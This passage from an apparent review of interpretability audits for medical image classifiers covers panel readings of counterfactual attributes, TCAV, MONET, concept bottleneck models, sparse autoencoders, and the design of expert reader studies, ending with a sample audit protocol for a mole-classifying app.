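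The panel classed the other two attributes as likely confounders. Large upper lungs suggest chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which some studies find less often in Black patients, though the recorded rates may be misleading because doctors screen Black patients for it less. For the collarbones, the panel again suspected the mix of AP and PA views, because collarbones sit higher on portable AP films. Black Americans have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel expected more AP films, and therefore higher collarbones, among Black patients, but the attribute linked Black patients with lower collarbones.

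One possible explanation is that AP films made up 68.9% of the dataset's X-rays of Black patients and 75.9% of those of White patients, the reverse of what the panel had assumed and consistent with the attribute. But the difference is small. A classifier using only the view would separate the two groups with an AUC of about 0.54, so the view can explain only a small part of the race classifier's 0.961. Lang and colleagues say that a complete explanation needs further work. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) supports their suspicion in general terms, reporting that the way technicians take the films affects the prediction and that correcting for this reduces underdiagnosis bias.

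### Attributes without a description

Sometimes the experts could see a change in the animations but could not describe it clearly, or could describe it but not make sense of it. Lang and colleagues list this as a limitation but do not report how often it happened. The preselection for clarity probably kept most such attributes from the panel, so the 15 published readings make the classifiers look easier to interpret than they are. A count of these failures would have been one of the study's most useful results, because an auditor needs to know when an attribute that experts cannot name has a large effect on the score.

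The closest thing to a new sign was a paler eyelid margin, which raised the predicted chance of high HbA1c. The panel suggested that the paleness could come from disease of the meibomian glands (small oil glands in the eyelids), which is more common in people with diabetes. Other possible causes were make-up, medication and irritants.

Another candidate shows how flexible such explanations can be. In the retinal photographs, the score for male sex rose when vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, were more visible. Earlier research had suggested the opposite, and the panel proposed that short-sightedness or eye pigmentation might differ between the men and women in this dataset. Yet the paper also presents the finding as further evidence of sex differences in the choroid. If a result in either direction could count as support, the literature can do little to confirm the panel's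 interpretation.

### What discussion adds and what it costs

A clinician working alone would probably have missed the survivorship explanation for the arcus because, even with sound medical reasoning, she would have needed to know which patients the screening programme sent elsewhere. Similarly, the panel's knowledge of hospital care led it to the wrong expectation about the X-rays of Black and White patients, which a table of the dataset corrected. A panel is most valuable when data collection explains the signal.

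Panel review adds less to naming the change, because everyone after the clinicians read the clinicians' notes first. A later panellist who agreed that the eyelid looked paler was therefore not providing a second, independent observation. In the "independent" stage, people who had already seen the proposed answer did their reading and literature searches separately. Only one radiologist examined the chest films, and the study reports no separate descriptions from the two ophthalmologists, so we can't calculate how often two experts would have named the same attribute.

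Bennett and colleagues also acknowledge that a panel can't think of everything, that its members bring the biases of their training, and that it needs a strong facilitator to keep the more powerful members from dominating. They say it would have been prudent to recruit Black panellists with experience of racism in health care, but they made no deliberate effort to do so.

Independent ratings are easier to collect when the question is simple. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, six radiologists working independently each rated 40 altered mammograms for realism alone, which gave every image two or three ratings.

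Holland, Kaye and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, show that experts can also name unfamiliar patterns independently. They trained a network on retinal scans without diagnoses, then used software to sort the scans into 30 groups, each containing scans that the network treated as similar. Two teams, each with a senior and a junior ophthalmologist, separately looked at ten scans from each group and proposed up to three common features. They then checked these features on ten new scans and kept only those that fitted most of the new scans. The two teams gave matching descriptions for 27 of the 30 groups. Sixteen groups showed possible signs of macular degeneration that current grading systems don't include.

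These ophthalmologists had a different task, describing groups of real scans rather than the changes that move a classifier's score. They had only 90 minutes for all 30 groups, or three minutes each, and didn't have to explain why any pattern existed. Still, Lang and colleagues could have used the same arrangement for the first step. Two clinicians would have described each animation separately, without being told its direction, and tried their descriptions on new patients before the whole panel met to discuss the reasons.

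## Starting from named clinical concepts instead of free description

Concept methods start with named clinical concepts, such as "blue-white veil", and test whether the classifier responds to each one. The dermatologists in the 2023 audit and the panel at Google instead looked at pictures first and then described what they saw.

### From example images to a score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used version of this approach, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV uses the activations of one chosen layer, which are the numbers its nodes output when the network processes an image. If the layer has m nodes, each image's activations are a point in m-dimensional space.

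The investigator runs two sets of images through the network, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't, and records the activations. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the activations from images with the concept.

Suppose a layer of the mole classifier had only two nodes. Photographs with a blue-white veil have average activations of (4, 6), and photographs without one average (1, 2). A simple linear classifier puts the boundary halfway between these averages, at right angles to the line that joins them. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives the concept vector v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

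The next step uses gradients, as Grad-CAM does. If f(x) stands for the activations of image x, and h for the "malignant" score as calculated from them, the image's sensitivity to the concept is

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

This is how fast the score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the veil direction. The gradient differs from image to image, so the investigator repeats the calculation for every image of the class. For five melanomas, it might look like this:

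| Melanoma | Gradient | Calculation | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.30 − 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.18 + 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 3 | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.12 − 0.32 | −0.20 |
| 4 | (0.1, 0.0) | 0.06 + 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 5 | (−0.1, 0.3) | −0.06 + 0.24 | 0.18 |

The TCAV score is the share of images with a positive S(x), here 4 out of 5, or 0.8. It ignores the size of the effect, so melanoma 4 counts as much as melanoma 2, and a concept that always raises the output, even slightly, gets the maximum score of 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the sizes instead, and that would often be more useful for an audit.

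Any two sets of images, even random ones, produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues recompute it many times, typically 500, each time with a different random set of images standing for "without the concept". They keep the concept only if the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5. This removes unstable concepts, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones matter much. If the scores vary by about 0.1 from run to run, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs would pass easily.

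### Testing TCAV on known answers

To check the method, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each. For one network the word always matched the picture, and for the others it was wrong at different rates. They then removed the words and measured accuracy again. A network that still did well must have been using the picture. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "word" closely followed these results.

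The researchers also showed heat maps from two of the networks to 50 online workers and asked how important the picture and the word were. The workers correctly identified which was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is a good result for TCAV, although the researchers knew in advance that only two concepts were worth testing.

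The medical example was a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the scores were high for signs that doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade also scored high, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to make the model give those aneurysms less weight at grade 1. She didn't have to work out what the model was looking at, because the test used clinical concepts she already knew.

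### A name does not fix what the vector contains

The vector represents whatever separates the two sets of images, which may include more than the investigator intended. Kim and colleagues made a vector for "CEO" from photographs of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the photographs. Similarly, if most of the example photographs with a blue-white veil came from a clinic that lays a ruler beside the lesion, the "veil" vector would partly represent the ruler. An easy way to catch this is to sort a new set of images along the vector and show a dermatologist the images at both ends.

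The vector also depends on which examples the investigator uses. Maksudov and colleagues, whose X-ray directions worked for enlarged hearts but often failed for small findings, compared such vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, vectors from different batches of 500 images in one American collection had an average similarity of only 0.27. Between two collections, the similarity was 0.10.

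Averaging the vectors within each collection made them much more similar. Two averages from the same collection had a similarity of about 0.97, but averages from different collections reached only 0.41. That is still far above chance, and Maksudov and colleagues present it as evidence that the concept carries over between collections. But averaging removes the noise from small samples, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from real differences between the collections, such as patients, equipment and labelling. An auditor who takes example images from one hospital is therefore testing that hospital's version of the concept. The study is preliminary, and its vectors come from a network that reconstructs X-rays, not from a diagnostic classifier.

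### MONET and automatic concept labels

Specialists have to find example images for each concept, and few medical image collections have labels for anything beyond the diagnosis. Su-In Lee's group at the University of Washington, which had worked on the dermatology audit, built MONET (Medical Concept Retriever) to label concepts in images automatically. The audit's two readers, Cai and Daneshjou, co-authored the MONET work with others, according to the Allen School's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024).

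MONET consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training moves each image's list closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. MONET was trained on 105,550 pairs of images and text from PubMed articles and textbooks, as *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models* also describes. A user can then type "ulcer" and get a score for every image in a collection, based on how close the image's list is to the word's. This lets users add a new concept by typing a phrase instead of spending a week labelling images.

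Two board-certified dermatologists looked at the images that MONET ranked highest for erythema and confirmed that they showed red skin. This check was lenient because it covered only the model's most confident matches. The developers also compared MONET with dermatologists' manual labels for 1,645 clinical images. Across the 21 concepts with enough examples, its average AUC was 0.766, compared with 0.692 for both a network trained directly on the dermatologists' labels and CLIP, a general image–text model. MONET exceeded 0.7 on 19 of the 21 concepts, and the trained network did so on 11. The Allen School's account of the published version describes MONET only as comparable to such trained models.

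An AUC of 0.766 means that, for a typical concept, an image without the concept scores higher than an image with it nearly a quarter of the time. Such scores would be a poor basis for describing one patient's mole, but they can be good enough for comparing groups across thousands of images, provided the errors aren't concentrated in one group.

### What MONET found in the training images

The developers used MONET on ISIC, the archive that supplied the audit's dermoscopic images. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, their own short account, emphasises that the association between concepts and malignancy varied with the source of the images. Redness was the clearest case. Redder images were more often malignant in the set from a Barcelona hospital but more often benign in the set from the Medical University of Vienna.

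A classifier trained on the Vienna images had an AUC of 0.885 on other Vienna images and 0.707 on Barcelona images. Terms such as "erythema" and "salmon" distinguished one group of similar-looking Barcelona images. The classifier labeled 55 of the 74 malignant images in that group as benign, which would be expected if it had learned to associate redness with benign images.

A difference like the one between Barcelona and Vienna could explain why, in the dermatology audit, redness made some devices more likely to predict melanoma and others less likely. Researchers can use labels on the training images to find signs of such a difference within an afternoon.

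The evidence that MONET can find the cause of a classifier's errors is weaker than its success rates suggest. In each of 100 trials, the developers trained a classifier on images in which a chosen concept appeared in every malignant image and no benign one, then tested it on images with the opposite pattern. MONET listed the chosen concept first in 59% of trials and among the first three in 89%. But a trial counted as a success if the concept appeared in the list for any of the roughly 20 groups with high error rates. Lists of terms picked at random from the 48 candidates would put the concept first in about 34% of trials and among the first three in about 72%. MONET did better than that, but CLIP, with 27% and 66%, did not.

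### Building the vocabulary into the classifier

Instead of testing an existing classifier for concepts, developers can build one that has to use them. A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each concept is present and then calculates the diagnosis from those estimates alone:

$$\text{score} = b + w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n$$

Each c is the estimate for one concept and each w is that concept's weight, so a dermatologist can read the weights like a list of rules. In the version that used MONET's labels to predict melanoma, "blue" had a positive weight and "regular" a negative one, as a dermatologist would expect. Such models normally need detailed annotation, as *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* points out, so automatic labels are attractive here.

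Only the second step is transparent. An ordinary neural network still produces the estimates, and its number for "blue" could reflect the lighting as much as the lesion.

The length of the list also matters. With 48 general skin terms, the MONET version had an AUC of 0.896 for melanoma and 0.854 for malignant growths in general. When dermatologists cut the list to the 11 terms they considered relevant to melanoma, the AUC for melanoma hardly changed (0.892), but the AUC for malignant growths fell to 0.805. Some of the discarded terms evidently helped identify other cancers.

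Explanations in clinical terms are still less common than image-based ones. The review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers with explainable AI for skin cancer. Of these, 17 used image-based explanations and 8 used text based on dermatologists' concepts.

The best-known system of the second kind comes from Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. It explains its diagnoses in the terms dermatologists use. The reader study had 116 clinicians. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, a later German study, their trust in the system and confidence in their diagnoses rose.

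A 2025 follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, measured diagnoses and eye movements. Seventy-six dermatologists assessed 16 dermoscopic images of melanomas and moles using a system that gave detailed explanations. Their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher than with an AI system that gave no explanations. If half of the images were melanomas, one extra correct diagnosis would add 6.25 points, so the average gain was less than half a correct diagnosis per dermatologist. Dermatologists made more eye fixations when they disagreed with the system and when the lesion was complex, which the researchers interpret as a higher mental load.

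The gain in accuracy is small but more informative than the gain in trust, which may come simply from the familiar vocabulary. Neither gain shows that the explanations are faithful.

### Sparse autoencoders and machine-made names

With TCAV and MONET, someone has to think of a concept before testing it. Sparse autoencoders instead extract candidate concepts from the model itself. They address the problem that a single node in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the node hard to name.

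A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to copy the activations x of a trained model by way of a much longer list of features z:

$$z = \max(0,\; Wx + b) \qquad \hat{x} = Vz + c$$

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to keep this loss low:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises a bad copy, and the second penalises active features. The autoencoder might turn 1,000 activations into 8,000 features, of which only 40 are above zero for any one image. Because each feature is rarely active, the images that activate it often have something in common. A person or software can look through those images and name the feature.

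In *DermFM-Zero*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to an image–text model trained on more than four million dermatology images and image–text pairs. They ran the autoencoder on 827 dermoscopic and 3,056 clinical images and used the model's own text network to name the resulting features. Some features responded to structures such as blue globules and pigment networks, others to body parts such as an arm or an ear. A classifier that used only these features reached an AUC of 0.939 for melanoma, close to the 0.947 of an ordinary classifier built on the same model.

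The comparison with fixed vocabularies is less clear, because the paper reports two different AUCs for the MONET model with a predefined list of concepts. One passage gives 0.765. Another gives 0.811, and lists 0.765 as the AUC for MONET with sparse, automatically discovered features. The fixed list did better on CLIP (0.757 against 0.707) and, if the second passage is right, on MONET too. In that case, the discovered features did better on only one of the three models, the researchers' own. Yan and colleagues conclude that the approach works only if the underlying model is already well organised. This fits their numbers, but it makes the approach harder to use when an auditor can't choose the device.

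For images with rulers, purple pen marks or hair, they also switched off the five features that responded most to each artefact. The AUC rose by 12% to 38%, depending on the artefact. This supports the idea that the artefacts affect the model through these features, whatever names the software gave them.

Clinicians rated machine-made names in a study that used hospital records rather than images. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on models that predict, among other things, whether a patient in intensive care will die. Each feature stands for a few measurements over a period of time, such as those of a patient in shock who needs drugs to maintain blood pressure. A language model named the features, and four clinicians rated 30 of the names for plausibility. Their average ratings ranged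 from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. Those 30 names covered about one in forty of the autoencoder's 1,280 features.

The same clinicians compared written explanations based on these features with explanations based on a list of influential measurements. By majority vote, they preferred the feature-based explanations for reasoning in clinical concepts and for being useful in practice. The two were nearly tied on faithfulness. When the researchers removed the features' names, the feature-based explanations were no longer clearly better than the list-based ones. Much of the advantage therefore came from the language model's wording, and a language model can make almost any set of measurements sound medically sensible.

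Two other results are better evidence for the features themselves. Switching the features off in order of estimated importance damaged the predictions more than switching them off at random. When Yeo and colleagues retrained everything from scratch, matching features shared 77% of their measurements. The features therefore affected the models and were mostly reproducible, but a clinician who approved a name would have to recheck it after retraining.

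### A fixed list or an open one

A fixed list of clinical concepts is quick to use, and nobody has to decide afterwards which phrases mean the same thing. The investigator can test the same concepts on every device and every hospital's images and compare the numbers directly. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 example pictures for a concept.

Omissions from the list are harder to see. The MONET analysis of ISIC used 48 clinical terms and eight others for artefacts and colour casts, such as gel, nails and orange stickers. It did not include image sharpness, one of the shortcuts in the COVID-19 collection COVIDx. A classifier that depended on sharpness could pass all 56 tests, and nobody would notice the gap because the results cover only the listed terms.

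Free description can pick up such a feature if a reader notices it and has a word for it, but the experts in Google's panel review did not always have one. A sparse autoencoder has an advantage here because its features are numbered. An investigator can switch off feature 512, for example, and measure the effect before anyone knows what the feature represents.

Automatic naming loses much of this advantage. Software that picks the closest phrase for each feature always finds one, even if it fits badly, so it reports an unfamiliar pattern as "irregularity". Clinicians can decline to name a feature, or test a name on new images, as the ophthalmologists in Holland and colleagues' study did.

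An auditor can also use the two approaches in sequence. They could collect example images for each preset term derived from the dermatology audit's free text, including unusual ones such as "cooler color temperature". TCAV would then score each term across the whole image collection, which is too large for two dermatologists to review pair by pair.

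## Choices in designing an expert review

A dermatologist can describe about 40 counterfactual pairs an hour, so she can review only a small sample of the images a device might process. An audit team must decide how to draw that sample, which control images to mix in, who should read the images and how to combine the readers' notes. Most of these decisions either trade one kind of error for another or use up specialists' time.

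### How many images an audit needs

If an attribute occurs in a share p of images, the chance that n random images contain no example of it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an attribute appears in 5% of images, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing no examples of it, so a team that checks only ten will probably miss it. With a hundred images, the chance of missing it falls to about 0.6%. The team needs 59 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one example, or 299 if the attribute appears in 1% of images.

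The reader also has to notice the attribute. If she notices it in only half of the images where it appears, the chance that she never mentions it in 100 images rises from 0.6% to 8%.

Establishing an attribute's direction takes more images than finding the attribute. An attribute present in 5% of images will appear in about five of a hundred. If it has no consistent direction, each example is equally likely to fall on the benign or the malignant side. Five examples would then split at least four to one about 38% of the time, which would count as predominant under the dermatology audit's rule. With 400 images and 20 examples, chance alone would satisfy the rule about 12% of the time.

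Reviewers can learn little about small groups from a random sample. If 5% of a device's users have dark skin, only about five of 100 randomly chosen photographs will show dark skin. The team can instead draw a fixed number of photographs from each group, but it must then reweight the results to describe the device's users as a whole.

Classifier errors are also scarce. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether explanations look less plausible when a classifier is wrong, but they warn that an accurate model and a small test set may not provide enough errors to tell. Their own brain-tumour classifiers were right about 89% of the time, so 100 scans would contain only about 11 errors.

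### What prescreening removes

DeGrave and colleagues screened out failed pairs, along with every lesion that failed for any of the five devices. This made the readers' notes easier to interpret but also changed which images the results apply to.

A pair of images that doesn't cross the threshold doesn't show the reader anything that changed the device's decision. However, the pair may have failed to cross because the device relies on a feature the generator can't change. If a device called every lesion with surgical ink malignant and the generator couldn't erase ink, excluding pairs that don't cross would remove all the inked lesions, along with the evidence that the device relies on ink.

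Keeping only lesions that work for every device also magnifies any weakness of the generators. For example, a sample might have 100 lesions on hairy skin and 100 on smooth skin, with generators that succeed on 70% of the hairy ones and 90% of the smooth ones. For a single device, 70 hairy and 90 smooth lesions remain, so 44% of the sample is on hairy skin. If five devices succeed or fail independently, only about 17 hairy and 59 smooth lesions work for all five, and the proportion on hairy skin falls to 22%. A team with more reading time could use every lesion that works for a given device, and use the shared lesions only when comparing devices.

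Keeping a log of rejected images and the reasons for rejecting them takes almost no effort. The team can use it to compare rejected and retained images by skin tone, hair, diagnosis and original score, and to report which patients the findings may not cover. People who won't read the pairs later should do the screening, because a reader who has already seen them may have formed a view of what changes.

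### Controls for the pictures and the readers

Experts can describe a picture fluently even if it contains no information about the device. Controls show how much of their descriptions they would have written anyway, and how much they miss.

Lang and colleagues used cataract as a task with a known answer, because ophthalmologists already knew its signs. Jin and colleagues built a stricter test from artificial brain scans. A generator drew round tumours for one label and irregular tumours for the other. On one of four types of MRI scan, the shape always matched the label, and on another it matched 70% of the time. The classifier could have learned from either type or both.

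To find out whether the classifier used both types of scan, Jin and colleagues tested it on images in which only one type showed the correct shape. The classifier was right 99% of the time when the fully reliable type showed the correct shape, and never when only the less reliable type did. It had not used the less reliable scan, so an explanation that highlighted that scan would have been wrong. This check is essential because a classifier doesn't necessarily use every feature that predicts the label. Jin and colleagues also caution that nobody knows how well results from synthetic images carry over to real patients.

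**Planted shortcuts.** A planted shortcut can test the readers, much as the red dot in the dermatology audit tested the generator. The team trains a classifier on images in which every melanoma has a faint pink tint, confirms that the tint changes the classifier's score, and mixes this classifier's image pairs with those of the audited device. The tint is faint because a strong one would overstate how well readers notice subtle changes. If readers mention the tint in 12 of 20 pairs, they are missing about 40% of changes that subtle.

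An expert review can include explanations from a model that has learned nothing, as a baseline. Arun and colleagues compared heat maps from trained and randomized networks. An untrained network is less useful for counterfactuals, because it tends to score all images alike and few pairs would cross the threshold. A classifier trained on shuffled labels is more practical, and the 2026 melanoma audit that used diffusion counterfactuals had 18 such classifiers. If readers report darker pigment in 60% of the device's pairs and 35% of the shuffled-label pairs, only the 25-point difference is evidence about the device.

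Jin and colleagues compared heat maps with a simpler baseline, randomly shuffled versions of the same maps. They scored both by removing parts of each image, from the hottest to the coolest, and measuring the area under the curve of the classifier's performance, where a smaller area means a better map. For one knee-MRI classifier, the best of 16 methods scored 0.70 and its shuffled maps scored 0.75, so the best method was barely better than chance. Clinicians would recognise a shuffled map as noise, so a reader study needs a more convincing fake, such as a map from another patient.

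A review can include unaltered pairs, in which the two images are identical, so any difference a reader reports is a false alarm. Readers who know that some pairs are identical may feel freer to answer "no difference", but they may also become too cautious about faint changes. The retinal study and the 2026 mammography study mixed real images with generated ones, but they did so to test realism rather than to measure false reports.

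Unaltered pairs cost only reading time. A shuffled-label or planted-shortcut classifier also needs its own generator, which can take weeks to train.

### Choosing and preparing the readers

For finding rare attributes, adding images helps more than adding a second reader. Suppose an attribute occurs in 5% of images and each reader notices it 60% of the time. If the team can collect 200 readings, one reader with 200 images would miss the attribute in every image 0.2% of the time, while two readers with the same 100 images would both do so 1.4% of the time. But with only one reader, the team can't distinguish her habits from the device's behaviour. She may, for example, mention hair more than anyone else would. A second reader would reveal the difference, and a third can suggest which of the two is unusual.

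The readers' specialty should match the images, though other staff may know more about how the images were made. A radiographer, for instance, may be better able than a radiologist to explain why a film is dark. Engineers can contribute too, but the team should keep their ratings separate from those of clinicians, because an average of the two would be hard to interpret. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study by Bienefeld and colleagues of 112 clinicians and developers, who wanted different things from explanations. Developers put more weight on making the model interpretable and on finding new patterns, while clinicians cared more about clinical plausibility and established medical knowledge.

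Senior specialists recognise more signs, but they may dismiss a difference that has no diagnostic meaning, even though an audit needs to record it. Holland and colleagues put one senior and one junior ophthalmologist in each of their teams. This brings in both perspectives, but the junior may defer to the senior unless each writes down their observations first. Simple tasks may not need a specialist. In Jin and colleagues' knee study, the first author, who has a medical degree, drew boxes around the whole meniscus (a cartilage pad in the knee) without marking the tear.

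Readers need some practice, and the practice images can influence their answers. Lang and colleagues used images of cats and dogs to teach the panel how to read the animations without hinting at a medical finding. Practice pairs from the audited device would have suggested what to look for.

Expert readers are rarely completely independent of the study. The readers in the dermatology audit were co-authors, and Google's panel consisted of its employees and contractors. A co-author gains from a striking result and a contractor may want more work, though this doesn't show that anyone distorted a reading. An hourly fee that doesn't depend on the findings is probably the least bad arrangement, because paying per pair encourages readers to rush and not paying limits the pool to people with another reason to take part.

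### Four ways to combine experts' notes

Imagine that three dermatologists read the same pair. All three note darker pigment, two note brown spots, and one notes a cooler colour.

With independent rating, the team keeps the readers' notes as they are and reports that all three readers saw one change, two saw another, and one saw the last. This lets the team measure disagreement later, but it also leaves mistakes in the data and gives careless notes the same weight as careful ones.

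In adjudication, another expert resolves the disagreements. She might accept the brown spots and reject the cooler colour. Adjudication corrects careless mistakes and works well when there is a right answer, as with a biopsy. It is riskier for unfamiliar features, because the colour change may have been real and the adjudicator may be no better at seeing it than the two readers who missed it.

Open discussion would let the reader who saw the colour change point it out to the others. It also brings in outside knowledge, such as the Google panel's information about which patients had left the screening programme. But a confident or senior speaker can sway the group, and once the readers have talked, their agreement is no longer independent evidence.

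The Delphi method is meant to let experts exchange views without this pressure. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and they answer again, until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. This can take weeks, so the method is impractical for hundreds of image pairs and better suited to a short list of questions, such as whether a melanoma device may reasonably use brown spots on the surrounding skin. Experts may still drift towards the majority without new evidence, so convergence doesn't prove that the answer is right.

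### The time budget

In the dermatology audit, two dermatologists each read 192 images for each of five devices, a total of 1,920 readings that took about 48 hours of their time. At an hour a day, each reader would need about 24 working days.

Prescreening adds to this work. If only a third of reference images pass for all five devices, screeners must check 576 of them to keep 192. Each reference image has two altered images per device, which makes 5,760 altered images in total. At five seconds an image, each of two screeners would need eight hours.

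Auditing a single device with the same 192 images and two readers would take only 9.6 hours. A regulator could instead spend the full 48 hours on one device and have two readers describe 960 images, or three readers describe 640.

### What published guidance asks for

Few studies of explanations for medical AI consult clinicians. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) reviewed 102 works on medical imaging and found that 8% evaluated explanations only with physicians and 5% used both physicians and computational tests. In *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a later review that also covers other kinds of data, 18 of 62 studies reported clinical validation through physician feedback. The tutorial *Clinical XAI* notes that papers report agreement between raters inconsistently.

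*FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of consensus recommendations for medical imaging, advises developers to involve clinicians early in designing explanations and to evaluate the explanations quantitatively. It leaves most details of a reader study open.

Jin and colleagues' Clinical XAI Guidelines, which appeared in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2023, are more specific. They set five criteria:

- **Understandability:** clinicians can follow the explanation without technical training.
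- **Clinical relevance:** it fits the way clinicians reason about the task.
- **Truthfulness:** it reflects how the model reached its decision (what is elsewhere called faithfulness).
- **Informative plausibility:** it looks reasonable when the model is right and unreasonable when the model is wrong.
- **Computational efficiency:** clinicians don't have to wait too long for it.

To draw up the criteria, Jin and colleagues surveyed 30 neurosurgeons, who tried a prototype that graded brain tumours and displayed heat maps. Five physicians gave interviews and seven answered open-ended questions. The team also drew on its pilot experiments and a literature review, then asked two physicians and several researchers for comments. The clinical evidence therefore comes mostly from one specialty, one task and one type of explanation.

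The order of the criteria is their most useful feature for an audit. Jin and colleagues require truthfulness before informative plausibility, because developers who choose explanations that look right may end up with ones that make wrong predictions convincing. None of the 16 heat-map methods they tested met either criterion. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* summarises a 2026 framework for radiology that also starts with technical robustness, then considers the clinical task and the user.

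Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) introduced CLIX-M, a 14-item checklist, in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support*. They based it on recent papers and a qualitative study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The items cover the explanation's purpose and its clinical, decision and model attributes. Clinicians rate relevance, coherence and actionability on four-point scales, with no neutral option for the first two. Brankovic and colleagues recommend using several experts and advise against adding the three ratings into one score, except as a rough impression.

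The checklist is less helpful on faithfulness. For the item "correctness", Brankovic and colleagues suggest comparing an explanation with the ground truth, using overlap and hit rate for images. Jin and colleagues reject experts' outlines as the ground truth for an explanation, and their argument is better because experts draw outlines without reference to the classifier. For counterfactuals, Brankovic and colleagues find correctness hard to assess and suggest that the clinical ratings may be more appropriate. An audit that followed this advice could measure only plausibility. Brankovic and colleagues do acknowledge that clinical attributes may not matter if the sole aim is to find faults in a model.

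Brankovic and colleagues call CLIX-M provisional and plan a Delphi process to refine it. The EQUATOR Network, which catalogues reporting guidelines for health research, already lists it. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* argues that CLIX-M still needs prospective validation in clinical settings.

*Exploring the potential of XAI methods in generating clinically meaningful explanations*, a study of blood-sugar prediction, is an early use of CLIX-M. Clinicians compared the model's decision paths with standard protocols, and the study checked the model's thresholds against the literature. It concludes that the patterns reflect mechanisms rather than coincidence, and that this satisfies CLIX-M's requirement for plausibility. The review could support the claim about plausibility, but not the claim about mechanisms. CLIX-M has a separate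 item for causal validity, where Brankovic and colleagues warn that popular explanation methods show only correlations.

Neither Jin and colleagues' criteria nor the CLIX-M items require blinding or a minimum number of images or readers, so a team can satisfy much of both with a small, unblinded review.

### A sample protocol for one device

This plan is for a hypothetical phone app that classifies moles and assumes the auditors have the classifier's weights. It needs three generators and about 24 hours of dermatologists' time, half as much as the 2023 audit took.

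1. **Write down the question and the rules.** The team specifies which users and cameras the audit covers, and what will count as a finding. For example, at least two readers must report the attribute, and it must appear more often in the device's pairs than in the shuffled-label pairs by a margin set in advance.

2. **Draw the images.** The team takes 125 photographs of light skin and 125 of dark skin at random, expecting about 80% to survive screening. With 100 left in each group, an attribute that occurs in 5% of a group has a 99.4% chance of appearing there at least once.

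3. **Make and screen the pairs.** The team tests the generator with an irrelevant mark, as in the red-dot test. Two people who won't be readers then check the pairs for artefacts and log every rejection. If too few pairs pass, the team draws more photographs and reports how many failed.

4. **Add the controls.** Software shuffles the following 300 pairs together and hides their origin:

| Source of the pair | Pairs | What the readers' notes show |
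|---|---|---|
| Audited device | 200 | Which attributes change, and in which direction |
| Classifier trained on shuffled labels | 40 | How often an attribute appears when there was nothing to learn |
| Classifier with a planted pink tint | 20 | How often readers miss a subtle shortcut |
| Identical images | 20 | How often readers report a change that isn't there |
| Device pairs shown again, with sides swapped | 20 | Whether a reader gives the same answer twice |

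The 40 shuffled-label pairs are enough only for common attributes. If a reader notes an attribute in 20% of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points.

5. **Recruit three dermatologists.** None of them works for the developer or will be an author of the report, and each receives an hourly fee. They practise on 20 pairs from an unrelated classifier, and the team discards the results. Practice and reading take eight hours each.

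6. **Collect independent notes.** The readers describe the first 60 pairs in their own words. The team then groups the phrases with them, without revealing any pair's origin, and offers the grouped terms as a menu alongside a free-text field. For every pair, the readers list the differences before choosing the image that looks more like melanoma, so that the question doesn't steer them towards known signs. They can also record "something changed, but I can't name it".

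7. **Lock the notes, then discuss them.** Once all the readings are in, the team reveals which pairs came from the device. The dermatologists meet a medical photographer and someone who knows how the training images were collected, if the developer will provide one. They suggest reasons for each attribute but can't change the original notes.

8. **Send the findings for testing.** Engineers receive the full list of attributes, with the counts for every reader and control, and try to change each attribute in real photographs. They also receive the pairs that nobody could describe, because an unnamed change may still have a large effect on the score.

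## Measuring agreement between experts, and between experts and the model

When several readers have described the same images independently, an auditor can calculate three kinds of agreement: whether the readers note the same attributes in a pair of images, whether they prefer the same one of two explanations, and whether they agree with the device about which image looks more diseased.

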